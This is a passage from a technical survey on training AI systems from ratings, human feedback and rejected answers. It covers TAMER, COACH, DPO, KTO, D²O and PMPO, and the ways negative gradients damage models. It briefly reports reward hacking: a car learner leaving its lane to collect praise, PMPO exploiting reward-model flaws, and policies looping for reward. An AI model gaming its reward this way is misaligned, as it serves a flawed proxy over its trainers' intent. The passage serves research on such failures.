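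Each rating also implies many comparisons. If a judge sorts 100 clips evenly into five classes, those 100 ratings put 4,000 pairs in order. A designer could train a Bradley–Terry model on these pairs, but they are far from independent, and the 950 pairs of clips that share a class remain unordered. White and colleagues therefore suggest using ratings first to get a rough reward, then preferences to refine it.

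Annotators can also use ratings to show that both clips are terrible, which they can't do by choosing the better one. A learner trained only on preferences may keep outperforming the alternatives without any indication of how far its behavior still falls short.

Rating was also quicker in White and colleagues' study, where people gave about 14 ratings a minute compared with 8.7 preferences. The difference was greatest for the cheetah, where the two clips often looked almost the same and choosing between them took more than twice as long as rating one.

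The argument for collecting preferences instead of scores is that preferences are less noisy. In experiments on a variety of tasks, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons. Comparisons are coarser than scores, so they give more accurate estimates only when their noise is low enough to compensate, which depends on the task.

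Scores are noisy partly because judges' standards drift. A drive that earns a seven on Monday may earn a five on Friday, after the judge has seen better ones. If the drives come from an improving learner, the later, better drives are judged more strictly, so the learned reward will understate the improvement. A judge who sees two drives side by side applies the same standard to both. R4 allows for some drift by letting the rater add new classes and merge old ones. Its participants could rate a clip −1 if it was worse than anything they had already rated 0.

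Raters also differ in how they use a scale. Kharyal and colleagues' participants used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. If one instructor's marks run from 1 to 5 and another's from 5 to 10, a regression on both sets will partly reflect which instructor gave the marks. Kharyal and colleagues avoided this by training a separate reward for each person. Differences in scale don't affect preferences, although people can still disagree about which drive was better.

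R4 tolerates random rating errors well. On a simulated pendulum, it did about as well with 80% of ratings moved up or down by one class as the earlier method did with 10%. Kharyal and colleagues show that when errors are random, R4 fits the average rating a clip would receive, so it ranks clips correctly as long as better clips get better ratings on average. A bias shared by annotators or a steady drift in their ratings can break that condition.

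### Feedback that depends on the learner's skill

A person can also give feedback while the learner is acting. Treating each "good" or "bad" as a reward and maximising the total can lead the learner to behave in unintended ways. For example, if an instructor praises a car for returning to its lane, the car can collect more praise by leaving the lane and returning again.

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, avoid this problem by not adding up future praise. Their learner learns to predict how the person would react to each action, and takes the action with the best predicted reaction. This is reasonable if the person considers an action's consequences before reacting to it. In Tetris, a learner trained this way cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times as fast as the best programs learning without a person.

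TAMER assumes that a person reacts to the same action in the same way throughout training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. It was bad, mediocre or good for the first two rounds, depending on the group, and mediocre for everyone in the third. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round was identical in all three groups, but its average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been mediocre and −10.8 if it had been good.

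No fixed reward can be positive for one group and negative for another when the action is the same. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback is closer to the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the action, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average value of the actions the policy would take in that situation. Suppose a driver at a red light has three options: driving through is worth 0, braking so late that the car stops over the line is worth 6, and stopping properly is worth 10. If the learner always drives through, braking late has an advantage of +6 and deserves praise. Once the learner always stops properly, braking late has an advantage of −4. Stopping properly then has an advantage of 0 because it is no better than usual. This fits the observation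 that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves.

A learner that treats the instructor's feedback as a fixed reward can end up preferring late braking to stopping properly. Most of its examples of late braking come from early in training, when the instructor praised it at +6, while most of its examples of stopping properly come from later, when the instructor no longer commented. Late braking therefore gets the higher average score. Ratings collected during training can cause the same error if the rater judges each clip relative to how well the learner currently performs.

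MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, uses the feedback $f$ to change the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ for the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy as it is. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this is a standard policy-gradient update, which improves the policy until it reaches a local optimum.

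Researchers tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action 30 times a second. It learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The tests also showed that TAMER can unlearn a behaviour even when the trainer rewards it. After many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, a single reward made the robot drive off, because it was smaller than TAMER had learned to predict. With COACH, any reward strengthens the behaviour. The trainer in these tests was one of the researchers, who knew which kind of feedback COACH needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

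Other trainers may instead react to how good the action is in itself, or to whether it is what they would have done. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour under either of these kinds of feedback, and even under advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three. This matters in practice because trainers are unlikely to know which kind they are giving.

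## How is this related to learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models to give answers that people prefer. It uses bad examples as well as good ones, and some of its methods are closely related to those for learning from undesirable demonstrations.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train a model by behaviour cloning on good answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, people choose the better answer in each pair, and developers fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the model to write answers with a high predicted reward, penalising it for moving too far from a *reference policy*, which is normally the cloned model.

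| | Learning from undesirable demonstrations | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the behaviour? | People or another policy | The model in training |
| What does the judge say? | "This is bad" | "This is better than that" |
| Does training collect new behaviour? | Often not | Yes |
| Does training fit a reward model? | Sometimes | Yes |

These are typical cases, with many exceptions. For example, T-REX fits a reward model to comparisons of demonstrations, and the RLHF variants below drop the reward model, the new behaviour or the comparisons. The first row probably matters most in practice, because a model's own bad answers show mistakes it is likely to make, while a person's failure may show a mistake the policy would never make.

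### Rejected answers as undesirable demonstrations

A language model is a policy. Its situation is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next word or part of a word, and a complete answer is a trajectory. Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn, and the model writes one answer recommending cool running water and another recommending butter. If a judge prefers the first, the butter answer works as an undesirable demonstration paired with a better one for the same situation.

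Pairing a rejected answer with a preferred one makes it easier to tell what was wrong with it. If both answers are polite, grammatical and about the right length, those features can't explain the judge's choice. A single failed drive has no preferred drive to compare it with.

However, the judge only decides which answer is better, so a rejected answer may still be good and a preferred one may be bad. The judge has to choose one even if both recommend cool water or both recommend butter. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used preference dataset and found that the preferred answers were only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and that some of the preferred answers were toxic.

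### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the objective of RLHF's last stage,

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a known form:

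$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy gives the water and butter answers half the time each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The exponentials are $e^2\approx7.39$ and 1, so the best policy recommends water 88% of the time.

Calculating $Z(x)$ is impractical for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the calculation by solving the equation for the reward:

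$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. This leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

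where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the burn example, a policy that recommends water 88% of the time has an *implicit reward* gap of $0.5\ln\frac{0.88}{0.5}-0.5\ln\frac{0.12}{0.5}$, which is 1, the true gap. The policy thus doubles as a reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with making training much simpler and more stable.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, training with it can have damaging side effects.

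### The same update with different weights

Many of the methods for good and bad examples change the policy's parameters $\theta$ by a sum of the form

$$\Delta\theta\propto\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

In each term, a positive weight $w_i$ raises the example's probability, a negative weight lowers it, and a zero weight gives the example no effect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematical problems, uses this form to compare training methods, which differ in where the examples come from and how they set the weights.

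| Method | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations | 1 |
| Filtering | Demonstrations or the model's own answers | 1 if kept, 0 if removed |
| Policy gradient | The current policy's own behaviour | How much better than usual the result was |
| DPO | Pairs of answers | $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ for the preferred answer, and minus the same amount for the rejected one |

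Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. If a model's answers usually score 6, a policy gradient gives an answer that scores 8 a weight of +2 and one that scores 2 a weight of −4. Filtering might keep the first answer and remove the second one, but it would not push the model away from the second one.

DPO's weights depend on what the model has already learned. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weights are $\pm0.5\beta$. They shrink to $\pm0.05\beta$ when the preferred answer's implicit reward is 3 higher than the other answer's, and grow to $\pm0.95\beta$ when it is 3 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this adjustment could make the model degenerate.

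*DeepSeekMath* also compared several of these methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Filtering worked much better on the current model's answers than on answers generated before training, but only later in training, when the model had moved away from its starting point. GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question, did better still. *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to GRPO's varied positive and negative weights. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative weights, because GRPO also rewards some correct answers more than others and scores answers with a trained reward model.

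### Where the common form stops fitting

The common form is most informative when an example's label largely determines its weight. In SafeDICE, UNIQ and ContraDICE, it describes only the last step, weighted cloning. These methods first have to find the weights by solving another problem over the whole dataset, because matching or avoiding an occupancy measure requires accounting for where each action leads. That can't be determined from the action's label or its current probability.

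RLHF for language models usually avoids the problem by treating a whole answer as a single action. The model's words fully determine the text so far, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. But in a conversation, each answer also affects what the user says next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that developers often ignore this effect, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero between turns.

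The form also fits poorly when a method learns a reward first. T-REX and ordinary RLHF use the labelled examples to train the reward model, then update the policy on its own later attempts. A judge's rejection of the butter answer can then affect answers about sunburn that no judge has seen.

### KTO: single labels in place of pairs

A user who clicks "thumbs down" on an answer labels it as bad without comparing it to another. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a loss designed for such labels. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

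KTO first measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, $r=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It compares $r$ with $z_0$, the average of the same quantity over the policy's own answers. A labelled answer then has the value

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if it is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if it is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

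and training maximises the average value. The policy gains by making good answers more likely than the reference point and bad answers less likely. To save time, KTO estimates $z_0$ by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

In the common form, KTO's weight is $\pm\lambda\beta\,\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u=\beta(r-z_0)$. Its magnitude is largest, at $\lambda\beta/4$, when $u=0$, and is below $\lambda\beta/20$ when $u=\pm3$. KTO therefore gives little weight to examples that the model gets badly wrong, while DPO gives them the most. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps when the labels are noisy, since an example that looks badly wrong may be mislabelled. But KTO may also give too little weight to examples that are correct but hard to learn.

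The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for an imbalance between good and bad answers. With ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 times $\lambda_U$. For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving the bad examples more influence. The method can also use scores by treating answers above a threshold as desirable and giving extreme scores more weight.

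In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. One 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a standard preference dataset, scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. It still scored 50.0% when trained with KTO on only one answer from each pair. On another model, KTO outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers. That model still had some good examples to learn from, so the result does not show that bad examples alone are enough.

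Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better than KTO when the preferences are consistent and contain little noise. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to diffusion language models, and *SLIME* (2026) discusses KTO alongside DPO when introducing a new method.

### Dispreference optimisation

Duan and colleagues go further and discard every answer that people preferred, because so many of those answers were harmful. Simply lowering the probability of the rejected answers would damage the model. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D²O), therefore has the model write several answers of its own to each prompt and contrasts them with the rejected one. In a slightly simplified form, its loss is

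$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}-\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_1,\ldots,y_K$ are the model's own answers. This is DPO's loss with an average over $K$ answers in place of the single preferred one. If one of the model's answers happens to be harmful, the others dilute its effect.

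Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, on about 14,000 rejected answers and, for each prompt, 11 of the model's own answers. Separate reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared answers to measure how often each trained model's were better than the original model's.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins over original |
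|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Only lowering the probability of rejected answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| DPO on 14,000 pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO on the full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| D²O without the model's own answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| D²O without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |

D²O was less harmful than DPO trained on 23 times as many human labels, although it was also less helpful than the original model. Duan and colleagues gave the model extra instructions, some of them moral, when it wrote its own answers for training. Without those instructions, D²O reduced harmfulness only slightly (last row). The human labels were all negative, but much of the information about what to do instead came from the instructions.

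### Learning from negative feedback alone

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, separate the two kinds of feedback so that a designer can use either one alone. Their method, PMPO, maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ln\pi(y\mid x)]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ln\pi(y\mid x)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

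Setting $\alpha=1$ uses only the good examples and $\alpha=0$ uses only the bad ones. The last term keeps the policy close to the reference policy. It has the same gradient as cloning the reference policy's behaviour with weight $\beta$, so PMPO also fits the common form.

With bad examples alone, this last term is essential. In a single situation, let $b$ be the probabilities with which the bad examples show each action. The best policy is then

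$$\pi=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-b}{\beta-1},$$

as long as $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is at least as large as $b$ for every action. This is SafeDICE's subtraction, with $1/\beta$ in place of the share of bad data. In the green-light example, the reference policy would be the mixture of careful and reckless drivers, and the bad examples would come from the reckless ones.

| Action | Bad examples | Reference policy | $\beta=1.5$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=4$ |
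|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ease off | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| Speed up | 30% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 17% |

With $\beta=2$, the result is exactly the careful drivers' behaviour. A larger $\beta$ leaves some of the reckless behaviour. If $\beta$ is below 1.5, there is no best policy, because the objective increases without limit as the probability of speeding up approaches zero.

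In Abdolmaleki and colleagues' derivation, the ideal $\beta$ is one divided by the share of the reference policy's behaviour that is bad. If half is bad, the ideal $\beta$ is 2, the value they used when learning only from bad examples. They treat $\beta$ as a setting to tune because the share is usually unknown and varies between situations.

They first tested PMPO on standard mathematical functions, which it could optimise even from bad examples alone. They then tested it on simulated robots. In each situation, the policy proposed four actions, and a learned value function marked the best two as good and the other two as bad. Learning from the bad actions alone worked well when $\beta$ was above 1, but could quickly collapse without the last term. Learning from the good actions alone worked at every value of $\beta$ they tried. In these tests, "bad" meant worse than the policy's other proposals,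 so the actions it learned to avoid got better as the policy improved, unlike those in a fixed set of failed demonstrations.

An offline test with a robot arm that stacks blocks is closer to learning from demonstrations. The data contained 140,000 episodes from an earlier training run. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a value function on all of them and used it to label each step in the first 40,000 as good or bad.

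| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning all episodes | 24 |
| Good steps only | 27 |
| Cloning all episodes, plus good steps | 26 |
| Cloning all episodes, minus bad steps | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Here "minus bad steps" means training against them with a negative weight. This roughly tripled the reward, while extra weight on good steps alone barely increased it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong. They also don't report results for cloning all the episodes with the bad steps removed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from pushing the policy away from those steps and how much from no longer copying them.

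Finally, they trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model ranked four answers, and the top two counted as good. PMPO could learn from either half alone, but it learned fastest from both, and its results were competitive with DPO's. It was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Midway through training, its answers began to worsen according to GPT-4, an independent judge.

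### Combining demonstrations and preferences

A learner can start by imitating demonstrations and then improve using preferences. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) was an early paper to combine the two with deep neural networks. Its system first learned to imitate human play, then practised the game while a judge compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long. A reward model learned from these comparisons. In most experiments, the judge was a program that used the true game score.

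Combining demonstrations with preferences beat imitation alone in eight of nine games according to the paper's main text, though its abstract says seven. Demonstrations were especially useful in games where random play rarely achieves anything. In Montezuma's Revenge, preferences alone led to no progress. In Q\*bert, the system did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. But in Enduro, where the human expert played relatively badly, demonstrations made the results worse.

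Ibarz and colleagues also created comparisons without asking the judge, by assuming that any clip of human play was better than any clip of the system's early play. This turns the system's early attempts into undesirable demonstrations. In the game Private Eye, training on the judge's preferences seriously hurt performance unless it also used these automatic comparisons.

The usual RLHF procedure for language models also uses demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Developers can replace human judges with a program when it can check the result. *DeepSeekMath* started from a model trained on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on whether answers were correct.

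Large models may need demonstrations less. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with cloning followed by KTO. But models trained with DPO alone rambled and invented entire conversations.

### Feedback as evidence about a reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put demonstrations, comparisons and many other kinds of feedback into one framework. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice that a person made from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options with higher reward:

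$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta\,r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta\,r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

Here $\psi(c)$ is the robot behaviour that option $c$ corresponds to, and $\beta$ now measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. For a comparison, the options are the two clips, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown.

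Even switching a robot off fits this description, because the person could have let it continue. Suppose a learner assigns a 50% probability to the road ahead being dangerous. Stopping is worth 0, and continuing is worth −2 if the road is dangerous and 1 if it is safe. With $\beta=1$, an instructor would stop the car 88% of the time on a dangerous road and 27% of the time on a safe one. If the instructor stops the car, the learner's probability of danger rises from 50% to 77%.

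Jeon and colleagues interpret a punishment as evidence that the robot did worse than the person expected. A "bad" label on a recorded drive can likewise be understood as a comparison with an imagined drive that the learner never sees, which helps explain why a failure label alone gives the learner so little information. In a harmful success, the driver's choice to run a red light is evidence about what the driver wanted, and the annotator's choice of label is evidence about what the annotator wants. Only the label should count towards the reward that the learner is supposed to pursue.

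If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also request whichever kind it expects to be most informative. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, this meant requesting demonstrations at first and comparisons later, the order Ibarz and colleagues had used. The main weakness is that the learner has to guess which options the person considered. If a driver didn't know about a quicker side street, a learner that counts it as a rejected option will wrongly infer that the driver disliked it.

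Knox and colleagues question another assumption, that people compare clips by adding up the rewards in them. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step, and two clips of equal length show it walking towards its goal in one and away from it in the other. Both clips have the same total reward, but most people would prefer the one where the robot walks towards its goal. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available.

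If Knox and colleagues are right, a reward model fitted to preferences actually learns each action's advantage over the best action, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. Using these advantages as rewards would still lead to the right policy if they were exact. But if errors make the advantages around a loop add up to more than zero, a policy can keep gaining reward by repeating the loop forever. They therefore recommend choosing the action with the highest learned advantage.

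### Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning

In Patel and colleagues' failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, the "failures" are pairs of answers that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, not failed demonstrations. The closest thing to an undesirable demonstration in their experiments is the answer labelled worse in each pair. They gave 20,000 prompts to a language model before and after training it to be less toxic, and always labelled the answer from after training as the better one.

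Their reward is the sum of two parts, one learned from every pair and the other only from the failures. The version that finds its own failures starts by treating the hardest 20% of pairs as failures and reduces that share to zero during training.

On 10,000 comments written by people, this version was right where ordinary inverse reinforcement learning was wrong in 1,001 cases, and the reverse was true in 457. Patel and colleagues also used the learned rewards to train the original model again. About 6% of the model's answers were toxic after training with this version's reward, compared with 9% for the ordinary method's reward and 4% for the true reward. The paper's results show the opposite of its claim that the version that finds its own failures recovered the true reward most accurately.

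Failure-aware learning gives hard examples extra weight, whereas KTO gives them almost none. Which approach is better depends on whether the hard examples are informative or mislabelled. Patel and colleagues' labels must include some mistakes, because the less toxic model will sometimes have written the more toxic answer. Failure-aware learning would treat those pairs as failures and give them extra weight, which may be one reason the learned reward moved away from the true one.

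## Why can training against bad examples damage a model?

A negative gradient is a training update that lowers the probability of an example. It can damage a model for two reasons. First, the simplest losses keep falling as the probability falls, so training can keep lowering it forever. Second, the probabilities of all actions add up to one, so lowering the probability of a bad action raises the probability of others, which may be no better. SafeDICE, UNIQ and ContraDICE avoid both problems in their last stage because they never give a recorded step a negative weight.

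### A loss with no floor

Behaviour cloning minimises $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated action. This loss can't fall below zero. Reversing the sign to train against a bad action gives $\ln p$, which has no lowest value. Cutting $p$ from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.01% to 0.001%, although the second cut makes almost no practical difference.

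Regression has a similar problem. Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, trained a simulated car to follow a lane from recordings in which every steering angle $\theta$ had a feedback score $f$ between −1 and 1. Their simplest loss for a predicted angle $\hat\theta$ was

$$f\,(\theta-\hat\theta)^2,$$

which pulls the prediction towards good angles and pushes it away from bad ones. Suppose that in one situation a good driver steered straight ahead (0°, score 1) and a bad driver steered 10° to the right (score −0.5). The total loss is lowest at 10° to the left. If the bad score were −0.9, it would be lowest at 90° to the left, and at −1 there would be no lowest point, so the prediction would run off to infinity. (The last layer of Beck and colleagues' network limits the output to the range of the steering wheel, so in practice the car would turn as sharply as it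 could.)

They tried two alternatives. The first was $|\theta-\hat\theta|^{2f}$, which is infinite at a bad angle but levels off far from it, so one good example can hold the prediction in place. The second was a separate network that predicts the feedback for any angle, and the car then uses the best-scoring angle. Adding more bad examples only strengthens this network's prediction that an angle is bad.

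The simplest loss nevertheless worked best. The training data came from 20 minutes of good driving and 40 minutes in which a person deliberately swerved or drifted to one side and came back. Over three training runs, the car trained with this loss stayed on the road more than 1.5 times as long as a car trained to imitate only the positive examples. The loss was probably stable because all the good driving had the maximum score and many of the corrections in the bad driving also scored well.

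### Where the removed probability goes

A policy usually computes a score for each action, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. One step of size $\eta$ against action $k$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_k=-\eta\,(1-\pi_k),\qquad \Delta z_j=\eta\,\pi_j\quad\text{for every other action } j.$$

The other actions' scores therefore rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a policy at a green light holds its speed 70% of the time, eases off 29% of the time and speeds up 1% of the time. The table shows what happens when training repeatedly takes a step of size 1 against speeding up.

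| Action | Before | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 70% | 78% | 99% |
| Ease off | 29% | 22% | 1% |
| Speed up | 1% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

The training doesn't penalise easing off, but the probability of easing off falls by seven percentage points in the first step, even though the probability of speeding up was only one percent to begin with. The score for easing off rises by 0.29, but the score for holding speed rises more, by 0.70.

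For a small step, an action $j$ that nobody penalised gains probability only if

$$\pi_j+\pi_k>\sum_i\pi_i^2 .$$

The right-hand side measures how concentrated the policy is, and here it is 0.57. The probabilities of easing off and speeding up add up to only 0.30, so easing off becomes less likely. If training instead penalises holding speed, the most likely action, one step lowers its probability to 57%, raises that of easing off to 42%, and slightly raises that of speeding up. The damage is therefore greatest when the policy is already confident and the penalised action is unlikely.

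Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that, in a simple classifier, penalising an option always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely alternative.

They then looked for the effect in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers. People or other models had written the answers, so the model being trained was unlikely to produce most of them. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both became less likely. Probability instead concentrated on the model's most likely next word at each point in the preferred answer. The average log-probability of the text formed from these words rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger rise than cloning gave the preferred answers (−130 to −90). The most likely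 words don't necessarily make a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration may explain why some models repeat the same phrases.

DPO is supposed to prevent this by reducing its updates once the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, finds that this reduction is often too weak for "easy negatives", rejected answers the model already separates well from the preferred ones.

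### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. In the burn example from the previous section, the best policy recommended cool water 88% of the time and butter 12%. A policy that recommends water 0.88% of the time, butter 0.12% and something else 99% of the time has the same DPO loss, because the factor of 100 cancels out. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the loss does not constrain the probabilities a policy gives to answers that are not in the dataset.

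In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. It is harmless if the probability goes to answers that are just as good. For example, when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings such as "yes". The probability can also go to the opposite answer. Training a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes".

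A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. As a simplified example, suppose one of these numbers measures how negative the word is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it in the direction of the difference, $1-2=-1$, which means less negative. The score of "Never" falls by 2 units and the score of "No" by 1, so the gap between them grows as intended. But the score of "Yes" rises by 1. The model has overshot "No", which is the same kind of mistake as moving the spoon past the person's mouth in the feeding task.

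For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors at each position, giving a total $H^+$ for the preferred answer and $H^-$ for the rejected one. They measure similarity as

$$H^+\!\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2 .$$

Pairs with a high score contributed most to displacement. Kim and colleagues also attribute displacement to similarity between answers, but they describe it as a problem that appears when training on many pairs at once. In their test, one update on a single pair worked as intended. In one-prompt experiments, Razin and colleagues found that longer training on a single pair can be enough to cause displacement.

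In the most worrying example, Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar prevented this, and worked better than adding ordinary cloning of the preferred answers to the loss. But removing pairs wastes data, and a pair of similar answers may be the only evidence about a subtle difference.

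### Partly correct answers

GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, can have a milder version of the problem, in which correct answers become less likely during training, or barely more likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this *lazy likelihood displacement* in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, GRPO gives each correct one a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one a weight of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When six of eight answers are correct, the weights are 0.58 and −1.73, so each wrong answer is penalized most on questions the model usually gets right.

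For each mathematics question, Deng and colleagues started from the original model and made a single update. For many questions, the log-probability of the correct answers rose several times as much when they removed the negative weights. The questions with the smallest rises tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. For example, a model asked how many odd primes are below 30 listed the primes correctly but then left out 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every word of that answer equally, including the correct steps.

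Their remedy, NTHR, reduces the penalty on words in wrong answers when the internal representations of those words resemble those of words in correct answers. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

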